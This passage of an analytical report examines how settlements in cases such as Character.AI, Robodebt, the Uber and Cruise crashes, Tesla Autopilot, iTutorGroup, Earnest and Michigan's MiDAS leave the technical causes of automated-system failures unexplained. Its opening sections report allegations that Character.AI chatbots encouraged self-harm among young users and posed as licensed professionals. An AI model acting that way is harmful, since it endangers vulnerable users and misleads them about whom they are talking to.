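Unless one of the settlements collapses, no jury in these cases will decide whether the conversations contributed to the deaths, what the founders knew about the risks or how much Google contributed. Safety researchers also lose a chance to learn why the chatbots responded as they did. A chatbot might encourage self-harm because of what its language model learned in training, because a user wrote harmful instructions for the character, or because the company did not filter conversations properly. Only the first is clearly a failure of the learned model. Internal test results and engineers' testimony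 might have shown which cause mattered most.

A public case began the next day, when Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and its founders. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes it as the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the app lacked effective age checks, parental controls and adequate content filtering. It also alleges that the founders knew the product was not ready when they launched it in September 2022, and that they had not finished the safety work they had called for that February in a paper on Google's language model LaMDA. The complaint's opening account of what they knew relies on that paper, news reports and podcast interviews, so the public still has no internal tests to examine.

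Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that investigations had found possible violations, including chatbots that posed as licensed professionals, according to a summary of their filing in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Before the bankruptcy, the states had tried and failed to agree on terms with the company, and only Kentucky had sued. The filing also gives some idea of how many people were exposed. By March 2025, users had created more than 21.6 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18, but nobody has published a comparable count of the people harmed.

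The bankruptcy court approved procedures for selling the business on November 4, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company, but governments can usually continue to enforce their laws. So Kentucky's case seems more likely than the families' cases to produce findings, although it could settle too.

The states want all users to have a chance to delete their data before a buyer takes over. Deletion would protect teenagers who confided in a chatbot, but it could also destroy conversations that investigators need, unless the company has to preserve copies.

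### The SEC's rule against denials

The SEC adopted its former rule against public denials, 17 CFR 202.5(e), to avoid the impression that it was punishing people for things that had never happened. According to the SEC, a typical settlement clause banned any public statement "creating the impression that the complaint is without factual basis". Defendants who said they had not admitted the allegations also had to say that they did not deny them. They could still testify freely and argue their side in lawsuits that did not involve the SEC.

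Several defendants challenged the policy on free speech grounds. The Second Circuit upheld it in 2021, but two judges on the Fifth Circuit questioned in 2022 whether it was constitutional. In *Powell v. SEC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit refused to strike down the policy as a whole but warned that particular clauses might go too far. Thomas Powell, who had paid $75,000 to settle the SEC's claims about oil and gas investments, and the other challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

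The SEC rescinded the rule in May 2026, before the Supreme Court had decided whether to hear the case, and said it would not enforce the clauses in old settlements. Its reasons included that most federal agencies manage without such a rule and that social media has made it hard to tell a public statement from a private one. The Court then declined to hear the case without comment, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court rejects bid to review SEC’s rescinded ‘gag rule’*. *Eight Years of NCLA Litigation* (2026), a press release from the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represented Powell, dates the decision to June 29. Powell's lawyers had warned that a future SEC could bring the rule back, and the Court's refusal to hear the case does not prevent that.

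While the rule was in force, readers could not tell from a company's silence whether the SEC was right, because the rule bound firms that could disprove the allegations as well as firms that knew they were true. A bare denial would not have helped readers much, since guilty companies issue denials too. The loss of detailed rebuttals mattered more. If the SEC alleged that a trading model had never worked, a firm with test results to the contrary risked breaking its settlement by publishing them. Researchers studying settlements from those years can look for the company's side in related private lawsuits, where it remained free to argue.

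The SEC had a reasonable argument for the rule. When the agency settles, it gives up the chance to prove its allegations, so a later denial starts a dispute that no court will resolve. But the rule kept rebuttals from readers, who could have assessed them and discounted the weak ones. Ending the rule may also affect how the SEC words its orders. Bloomberg Government's *SEC ‘Gag Rule’ Cancelation Removes a Settlement Bargaining Chip* describes lawyers' concern that the agency might write harsher orders if it could not prevent denials, but adds that the effect may be small if the SEC placed little value on defendants' promises not to deny the allegations.

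### Fiss against Solove and Hartzog

Long before there were AI cases, legal scholars debated what the public loses when cases settle. In *Against Settlement* (1984), Owen Fiss compared settling a civil case to plea bargaining. He argued that the poorer side may accept too little because it needs the money now or cannot afford a trial, and that the people who sign on behalf of a large group may not represent everyone in it. Fiss also thought courts exist to interpret and enforce public values as well as to end disputes. A judge who enforces or changes a consent decree years later has no trial findings to rely on.

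The FTC's commissioners had a similar problem when they reconsidered the Rytr order. The Character.AI settlements support Fiss's argument more strongly, because a trial might have made internal documents and sworn testimony public.

But Fiss was concerned with justice, and a court can reach a just result without explaining how a machine failed. A jury could hold Character Technologies liable for not checking users' ages and never consider what its language model had learned. A judge could also end the case on free-speech grounds before anyone examined the software.

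Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog take a more favourable view in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014). Nearly all of the FTC's privacy cases had settled, leaving very few court decisions, so privacy lawyers studied the complaints and consent orders much as they would study precedents, and advised companies accordingly. Solove and Hartzog argue that the orders came to work like common law, gradually making broad standards more specific, even though the orders did not formally bind other companies.

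Their argument is persuasive if the goal is to learn what regulators will not tolerate. Meta's agreement was with the Justice Department, but another company can still learn from it to compare the people eligible for an advertisement with the people who see it. State settlements, such as those with Earnest and with Pieces Technologies, which makes AI software for hospitals, can also guide lawyers. An engineer learns less, because Meta's agreement requires a smaller gap between the two audiences without identifying which signals in the data caused it. The approach also depends on a steady supply of public orders that remain in force. There are still few orders about AI, the FTC has withdrawn one of them, and confidential agreements like Character.AI's do not add to the supply.

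Solove and Hartzog are more convincing about standards of conduct than about the causes of failures. Fiss's preferred alternative, a trial, does not reliably uncover those causes either. A public inquiry can investigate them directly. A regulator could also use the settlement to require a company to publish its error rates and the results of the tests it ran after the repair, while still letting it deny liability.

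## The same failures in settlements and in full investigations

A few failures have led to both a settlement and a fuller account from an inquiry, safety investigation or trial. Comparing the two accounts is the most direct way to find out what settlements leave out.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government accused people of having been overpaid welfare benefits. It calculated the debts with a hard-coded rule that divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight. But benefits depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so the rule was reliable only for people with steady incomes.

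Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. Priya, an invented claimant, is out of work for the first half of the year. She correctly reports no income and receives A$500 in each of 13 fortnights. She then finds a job that pays A$1,300 a fortnight and stops claiming. Over the year she earns 13 × 1,300, or A$16,900, which the program divides by 26 to get A$650 a fortnight. Someone with that income should receive

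500 − 0.5 × (650 − 150) = A$250

The program therefore calculates that Priya was overpaid A$250 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her A$3,250, although she owes nothing. The bill would have been correct if she had earned A$650 in each fortnight while claiming the full benefit. According to theregisterau's newsletter article *Government to Pay $548.5 Million in New RoboDebt Settlement*, the government told people to prove that they did not owe the money, so Priya would have had to find evidence of what she earned years earlier.

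Victims filed a class action in November 2019, and the government settled it a year later, just before the trial. The Market Online put the value at A$1.2 billion, made up of A$721 million in repaid debts, A$398 million in cancelled debts and A$112 million in compensation. (The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal* gives A$751 million for the repayments.) Most of the total was money that the government returned or stopped demanding. The compensation averaged less than A$280 each for more than 400,000 people.

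The formula was already publicly known by then. The New Daily (2025) reports that in a first settlement the government conceded it had raised the debts unlawfully and calculated them wrongly. But the class action had been limited to unjust enrichment, a claim that someone is holding money they have no right to keep. The victims could win on that claim without showing which officials had known about the problem, or when.

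The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, had the much wider task of examining who had set up the scheme and why, and how the government had handled warnings and complaints. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the commission's account of its work, which included 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses and over 958,000 documents from the government. In the preface, Commissioner Catherine Holmes writes that she had expected to uncover how such an unreliable method became government practice, but was startled by the "myriad of other ways" in which the scheme had failed the public.

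The commission's final report came out in July 2023. According to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, the commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not follow the income rules in the Social Security Act. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission as calling the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019.

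The commission also found evidence suggesting misfeasance in public office, which roughly means that officials knowingly misused their powers. Lawyers for the victims then brought a new claim, and LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that it uncovered further evidence. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the original compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers expected to begin making payments in October 2026.

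The technical cause still looks the same after the inquiry, because Priya's bill was already enough to show the fault in the formula. The inquiry mainly changed the explanation of why the scheme lasted so long. Some of that explanation may still be missing, since the second settlement ended a case in which a court could have tested the new evidence.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was in the driver's seat. Eleven days later, a lawyer for Herzberg's family announced that "the matter has been resolved" (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). The lawyer did not reveal the terms and Uber declined to comment, so the public learned nothing about the cause from the settlement.

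The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took 20 months to finish its report. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study from the same investigation, lists how the software labelled her and where it predicted she would go.

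| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

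The labels came from a classifier, which engineers normally train on data. Its mistakes mattered so much because of how people had designed the rest of the system. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object while she was crossing the road. It also assumed that anything labelled "other" was standing still.

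The software could sometimes predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It was not designed to assign pedestrians the goal of jaywalking. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) points out that Uber should have anticipated the danger. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally encountered people crossing in the middle of the block.

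About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that it could no longer steer around her. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision would require very hard braking (more than 0.71 g). The company was worried about false alarms and wanted to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The car travelled about 60 feet during that second.

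When the second was up, the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limit. Uber had also decided that in this situation the car should not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. The car instead sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown, and it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The delay and the classifier's errors made each other worse. Uber introduced the delay because it did not trust the system's hazard detection. Because the system then failed to predict Herzberg's path, more than four seconds passed in which gentler braking might have been enough, and the car ended up in the kind of emergency where the delay applied.

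After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, removed the braking delay, and let the car brake hard to reduce the force of a collision. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version and reported that this version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The test is evidence that better software could have prevented the death. But Uber ran the test itself, and because the new version included other changes, the test cannot show how much the braking delay or the lost history contributed.

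The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while streaming a video on her phone as the probable cause, rather than the classifier or the delay. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The board also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators, and listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as further factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Tests suggested that Volvo's system would have prevented the collision or reduced the speed of impact.

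The NTSB's investigation showed that the car detected Herzberg early, lost track of what she was doing and then delayed braking, while nobody was watching the road. Without the investigation, a reader might reasonably have guessed that the car failed to see her in the dark. The account is strong because it rests on recorded data, although Uber supplied the data and Uber and Volvo employees were in the technical group. Even if Herzberg's family had waited for the board's report, they could not have used it at a trial, because federal law bars its use in lawsuits for damages.

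### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. It ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Two federal settlements followed in 2024, and both penalized Cruise for what it had told the government. The *Consent Order* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, imposed a $1.5 million penalty because the company's first two written reports had left out the dragging. The order describes the crash in one paragraph without explaining why the taxi moved again, and it leaves the agency's separate investigation of the driving system open. It required Cruise to report regularly on its software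 updates and safety measurements, but not to publish those reports.

The other settlement was a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop a charge if the company meets certain conditions. Cruise paid $500,000 and, unusually, admitted the charge, but the charge concerned the false report, not how the taxi drove. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, explains the dragging in a single clause, which states that the taxi's detection system did not detect the woman underneath it.

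A much better explanation was already public. Cruise had hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the crash. Cruise (2024) told the California Public Utilities Commission that a judge there had ordered the company to attach the law firm's report to its request for approval of a state settlement. Cruise released the report and a redacted copy of Exponent's review that January.

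*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) used both documents to reconstruct what happened. As the woman crossed in front of the taxi, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She then stopped in the next lane, in front of the other car. The taxi's predictions showed that she and the other car might collide, but its planning software considered only collisions with the taxi itself.

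The impact threw her into the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. According to the consent order, the taxi braked but was "unable to avoid" her. Exponent calculated that it could have avoided her completely, but only by sending the braking command the moment she landed in its lane. It sent the command about half a second later. Reacting instantly is a very demanding standard, so the order's wording is not exactly wrong. But it omits that earlier braking might at least have reduced her injuries, and that the taxi had not responded to signs of danger for several seconds before that.

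After the collision, the software misclassified the run-over as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi began an automatic manoeuvre to reach a safer stopping place. An error about the taxi's own location also contributed, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the system did not recognise them. The taxi finally stopped because a wheel was slipping against her legs, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

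Exponent found no hardware or software failure, meaning that no component had broken down. The taxi had worked largely as designed in a situation the design could not handle. As in Tempe, a prediction system made a dangerous situation more likely, and a programmed response made the outcome worse. Koopman also criticises the design for moving the taxi before remote staff could look at the scene.

A review that the company paid for calls for caution. Koopman recommends assuming that both documents put Cruise in the best possible light, and Smith (2024), a law scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors, whose internal discussions the report does not cover. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but none of the regulators. Still, the passages that hurt Cruise are fairly credible, because its own consultants had little reason to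 invent them. For example, Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing the law firm's findings. Cruise also wanted to regain regulators' trust after California suspended its permits. Few companies accused of using a faulty tenant score have such strong reasons to publish an investigation of themselves.

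### Tesla's settlements and the Benavides trial

Tesla has settled several lawsuits over crashes that involved Autopilot, its driver-assistance software. The family of Walter Huang, who died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California, settled for a confidential amount in April 2024, just before the trial was due to start. The public can read the family's allegations, but no jury ruled on them.

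Another case did reach a jury. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement over a fatal Autopilot crash. In August 2025 a jury found the company 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

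If Tesla had foreseen a possible loss of $243 million, refusing $60 million would have made financial sense, legal costs aside, only if it put its chance of losing below about 25%. It may instead have expected a smaller award, or wanted to discourage other plaintiffs. Either way, there was a public trial because the company and the plaintiffs disagreed about what the case was worth. In Priest and Klein's model, such disagreements are what send cases to trial.

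The trial covered more than the driver's mistake. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer argued that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Jurors also heard Elon Musk's public claims about the software, and Tesla later argued that it was unfair to present those claims to them. Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

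The jury found the distracted driver mostly responsible but assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility. A confidential settlement could not have provided this finding. The finding is still much less precise than the NTSB's account of Tempe, because the percentage doesn't separate the software's performance from its safeguards or from the way Tesla advertised it, so an engineer cannot use it to work out what to repair.

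An appeal could still change the result. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending before the Eleventh Circuit, with its latest update in July. The Chamber has asked the court to throw out the verdict and reject what it sees as a new duty on carmakers to adopt non-standard safety features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want a reversal, or at least a smaller punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If Tesla wins because of how the court interprets product liability law, the ruling will change the company's legal responsibility without changing the record of how the car behaved.

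### The Apple Card investigation

The Apple Card case began in November 2019, when the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the card's algorithm had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. The post spread widely, and other couples described similar experiences. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, made the credit decisions.

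New York's Department of Financial Services investigated and published a report in March 2021. Its staff analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination against women. The department explained that spouses who share their money can still have very different credit histories, for example if one has only been an authorised user of the other's card. But it criticised the bank for its customer service and for failing to explain decisions clearly.

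In October 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued consent orders against both companies over other problems with the card. It said they had mishandled customers' disputes over transactions and misled people about interest-free payments for Apple devices. Apple agreed to pay a $25 million penalty, and Goldman agreed to pay a $45 million penalty and at least $19.8 million to customers. Neither order was about sex discrimination, but someone who remembered the accusation and later saw the penalties could easily assume that regulators had punished a sexist algorithm.

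The original accusation is still sometimes repeated without the finding. Chien and colleagues use Apple Card as an example of an algorithm that allegedly used protected characteristics explicitly. They cite New York's report and write "alleged", but in their brief mention they do not say that the department found no unlawful discrimination.

Agencies rarely publish a report that clears a company. If investigators find nothing, they can close the case without announcing that it existed, and the company usually prefers to avoid publicity. New York had a reason to publish because the accusation was already famous.

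Such reports are valuable because they show how often plausible accusations are wrong. Suppose an agency investigates ten lenders, finds discrimination at four and publishes only those four cases. A researcher who relies on the published record will think that every investigation found discrimination, when only 40% did. Publishing exonerations also lets other investigators check the methods used to reach them. The New York report, however, covered applicants in only one state and examined whether the lending was legal, and lending can be legal even when the model behind it makes poor predictions.

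### Why these cases are not typical

In each case, the legal claim determined what the settlement covered. The first Robodebt class action was about money the government had no right to keep, so the settlement returned it without establishing what officials knew. The charges against Cruise were about its reports, and the federal settlements barely discussed the taxi's software. People who had the technical records or could demand testimony gave fuller explanations, and they often found several causes where the public had heard of one. The two crashes involving self-driving cars resulted from both errors by learned components and engineers' design choices.

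A fuller account sometimes comes before the settlement. The engineering review of the Cruise crash had been public for eight months when NHTSA issued its consent order, yet the order did not include a technical cause. A settlement can omit a cause that is already public if the legal claim does not depend on it.

The fully investigated cases were unusual, so they don't show that settlements usually hide a complicated technical failure. They received so much scrutiny because people died or suffered terrible injuries, hundreds of thousands received government demands for money, or a complaint spread around the world. Self-driving cars also record their own behaviour to a fraction of a second, while a landlord may keep little more than an applicant's score. Ordinary cases could have simpler causes, such as a badly chosen cut-off, or causes that nobody can reconstruct because the records are gone.

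Five cases are also far too few to estimate how often settlements leave out an important cause. Even if someone picked five settlements at random and found that all five had left one out, the true share could still plausibly be as low as 55%, because at that rate all five would have the omission about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Nobody picked these five at random, and they do not all support the same conclusion, since the fault in Robodebt's formula was public before the settlement. Researchers would need a random sample of ordinary cases and access to the technical files behind them.

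## Cases called AI where people wrote the rule

In August 2023, news outlets reported that a US agency had settled its first lawsuit over AI discrimination in hiring. As far as the public record shows, the software in that case did nothing more advanced than compare each applicant's age with a number a person had entered.

### iTutorGroup's age limits

iTutorGroup is the brand name of three connected companies that taught English online to students in China. Their tutors included thousands of people working from home in the United States. In early 2020 Wendy Pincus, who was over 55, applied to become one of them. According to HR Dive, she received an immediate rejection. About a day later she sent in the same application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

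Pincus had in effect run a paired test on herself. She changed only her date of birth and got a different result, which is strong evidence that it was the reason for her rejection. But a single pair is not enough to identify the kind of software that made the decision, because a learned model that favored younger tutors could have produced the same results.

She complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against discrimination at work. When it sued in May 2022, the EEOC (2022) alleged that the companies had programmed their software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. It said that more than 200 qualified applicants had lost out. Written as a rule, the allegation is

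reject if (female and age ≥ 55) or (male and age ≥ 60)

Two round age cutoffs, one for each sex, look as if a person chose them. A model fitted to past hiring decisions would more likely have lowered applicants' scores gradually with age.

Even this simple rule's exact cutoff is uncertain. The summary of the allegations in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023) refers to women "over the age of 55" and men over 60, which would not exclude a woman of exactly 55. The code would settle the point, but the lawsuit ended before the two sides had examined the software. The docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* page shows that they planned to gather evidence first on whether the tutors were employees or independent contractors, and then on the rejected applicants only if they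 failed to settle. They settled in August 2023. The EEOC may have learned more in its own investigation, but it has not published the code.

The companies agreed to pay $365,000, an average of less than $1,825 per applicant. They denied the allegations and argued that the tutors were contractors, whom the age discrimination law does not protect. Both sides agreed that the judge could enter the decree without making findings of fact.

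The decree bans the companies from screening applicants by age and from asking for a date of birth before offering a job, although they may ask whether someone is over 18. They had already stopped hiring in the United States. If they start again, they must invite the rejected applicants to reapply and interview those who do. The ban on asking for a date of birth suits a hard-coded rule, because software that never receives the date cannot compare it with a cut-off. It would do less to restrain a learned model, which might infer age from a graduation year or the length of a career. The decree does not require anyone to test the software's decisions.

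### How the case got its AI label

The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the decree. Nor does it appear in the complaint, according to the law firm Seyfarth's alert for employers, *EEOC's Settlement Challenging Simple Algorithm Provides Warning for Employers Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The firm adds that a company doesn't need AI to reject older people when it already knows their birth dates.

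The EEOC linked the case to AI in its May 2022 press release, in which its chair, Charlotte Burrows, called the case "an example of why" the agency had launched its Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Fairness Initiative. The initiative also covered other kinds of hiring software, so Burrows could cite the case without claiming that iTutorGroup's program had learned anything from data.

Most of the coverage of the settlement did not make this distinction. Insurance Journal's *Tutoring Firm Settles EEOC's First Bias Lawsuit Involving AI Software* (2023) described "hiring software powered by artificial intelligence". South China Morning Post ran the same story, which it credits to Reuters, as *Chinese tutoring firm settles US agency's first bias lawsuit involving AI software*. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) used the AI label in its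 headline, and Bloomberg Law's *First AI Bias Settlement With EEOC Spotlights Pitfalls* (2023) described the case as being about "an AI tool". Law360's *Judge Approves Consent Decree in Hiring Algorithm Age Discrimination Case* (2023) went further and described the companies as "training their hiring algorithm" to reject older applicants. "Training" implies a learned model, but the EEOC had alleged only that the companies programmed the software.

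Law firms repeated the AI label to their clients, as in ArentFox Schiff's *EEOC Brings First-of-Its-Kind Enforcement Action Against Employer for Using Artificial Intelligence*. Greenberg Traurig's *EEOC Secures First Workplace Artificial Intelligence Settlement* quoted Burrows's remarks from the year before. A few lawyers were more careful. Akin hedged in its title, *EEOC Settles Over Recruiting Software in Possible First Ever AI Related Case*, and Epstein Becker Green's *How Much Does the EEOC and iTutorGroup Settlement Really Implicate Algorithmic Bias* emphasised that people had intended both the discriminatory inputs and the results.

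The timing probably contributed. The EEOC declined to comment until the judge had approved the deal, so in August 2023 reporters looking for the agency's view had only its statement from the year before. The EEOC (2023) announced the settlement on September 11, a month after the news stories, in a press release that did not mention AI. The Clearinghouse's summary, written in April 2025, still describes the software as "artificial intelligence (AI)-aided".

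Nothing the EEOC alleged against iTutorGroup depended on a learned model. Calling this an AI case could still turn out to be right, because the company may have used one somewhere in its hiring, and some legal definitions of AI are broad enough to include an age limit.

### Sorting the allegations against Earnest

The settlement with the student lender Earnest is harder to classify because it combines several kinds of decision. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced it in July 2025 in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, whose full headline refers to "Unlawful Practices Through AI Use". The settlement itself defines an "Artificial Intelligence Model" as "any algorithmic program or tool" that Earnest used for automated decisions about loans, so the term covers a score whose weights people set by hand as well as a neural network.

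The allegations fall into five groups. The table sorts them by what produced the decision. Earnest denies all of them.

| Paragraphs | Alleged practice | What produced the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 28–35 | Underwriters overrode the software inconsistently | Human judgement |
| 36–44 | A score penalised applicants from colleges with high default rates | Hand-weighted score |
| 45–50 | Earnest automatically declined applicants without a green card | Hard-coded rule |
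| 51–55 | Rejection notices gave wrong or vague reasons | A fixed menu, staff choices and a model of unknown type |
| 56–60 | Earnest did not test its models for unequal effects | Management decisions about models of several or unknown types |

The allegations about underwriters concern people who overruled the software. Earnest's written policy required senior approval for exceptions, but until 2018 underwriters could in practice change both the decision and the price. The policy listed five pages of factors to consider but did not explain how to balance them. An underwriter could offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm even if the score pointed to a higher rate. Staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages. If all this is true, it is evidence of inconsistent human judgement rather than an AI failure.

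The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office describes the software that Earnest first used for refinancing student loans as a scorecard with "human-selected variables and weights". Until September 2017, one variable was the cohort default rate, a US Department of Education figure for how often borrowers from a given college default. The office alleges that this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms, but it gives no numbers.

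A college's default rate may well help predict defaults on average, but it is a crude way to judge someone who wants to refinance, because that person has already borrowed and may have their own payment record. If 15% of a college's borrowers default, a score that deducts points for the college also penalises the other 85%.

The green card rule is as simple as iTutorGroup's age limits. Earnest applied it at the first stage, before applicants submitted a full application, without considering whether they could repay. The office alleges that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin. Anyone who read the program could have found the rule, yet Earnest kept it until June 2023, almost six years after it dropped the college variable.

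The allegations about rejection notices help explain how an applicant like Dana could get a useless letter. Employees had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions left out educational variables that the scores used. If the true reason was missing, the employee picked another. Someone refused because of their college might therefore have been told about their income and spent a year trying to fix the wrong problem.

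Earnest later introduced a model that generated the reasons automatically. It sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and the application then went to an employee who could not see why the lending model had declined it. The text does not establish that either model had learned from data. The failure resembles the common complaint that nobody can explain what an AI system has done, but a badly written program attached to a scorecard can also fail to give a reason.

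The final group is about missing safeguards. Earnest allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact. Its policy required someone to certify in writing that each new lending criterion complied with its fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received a certificate.

The best candidate for a learned model is in this group. In paragraph 58, the office alleges that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, "in part or in whole", to replicate its earlier decisions on refinancing. An obvious way to do that is to fit a model to the old decisions. Suppose two colleges each sent 100 applicants who were equally likely to repay, and the underwriters approved 80 from one college and 50 from the other. A model trained to predict those decisions would score well on accuracy by reproducing the gap, because its developers would be measuring agreement with the underwriters rather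 than whether people repaid their loans.

But Earnest's staff could also have replicated the old decisions by copying the scorecard's weights into a new scorecard. The office's wording elsewhere doesn't resolve this, because it alleges that Earnest "trained" the refinancing model on arbitrary human selections of variables but also says people chose that model's original weights. Earnest used different models at different times, so it may have later replaced the scorecard with a fitted model, or the lawyers may have used "trained" loosely, as Law360 apparently did.

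The assurance requires Earnest to keep a yearly inventory of each model's training algorithm, training data and parameters. That inventory would answer the question, but Earnest does not have to publish it. The $2.5 million payment does not help either, because it is a single sum that covers everything from the underwriters' discretion to the missing tests.

### Michigan's MiDAS fraud system

Michigan went beyond automatic rejection and automated accusations of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began handling unemployment claims in October 2013. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2023 opinion from the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit available on FindLaw, describes the system's use of "logic trees", which are branching sets of conditions written in advance, with each branch leading to a fixed result.

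When MiDAS flagged a claim, it sent the person a questionnaire with a multiple-choice question. Certain answers, or failure to return the form, led to a finding of fraud. The person had 30 days to challenge the finding before it became final. The state could then demand repayment with penalties, withhold new benefits, take tax refunds or garnish wages.

Suppose a worker named Marcus earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses his job and correctly claims benefits for the remaining eight. The agency averaged wages over the quarter, a practice called income spreading, much as the Robodebt formula averaged them over a year. Marcus therefore appears to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including those when he claimed benefits. By the time the questionnaire goes out, he has a new job and no longer checks messages from the unemployment agency, so he doesn't reply. The software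 then records a finding of fraud.

The state eventually reviewed its findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that it was wrong in 93% of those reviewed. The Associated Press (2017) put the number reviewed at 22,427. At a 93% error rate, nearly 21,000 people in the reviewed cases were falsely accused.

The 93% figure is the share of MiDAS's fraud findings that were wrong, not the share of all claims it handled badly. If a system processed 100,000 claims and made 1,000 fraud findings, 930 of them wrong, the error rate of its findings would be 93%, but less than 1% of claimants would have been falsely accused. The first figure is still more important for a program that punishes people. A reversal did not necessarily mean that the person had received the right amount, because people can be overpaid through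 an honest mistake.

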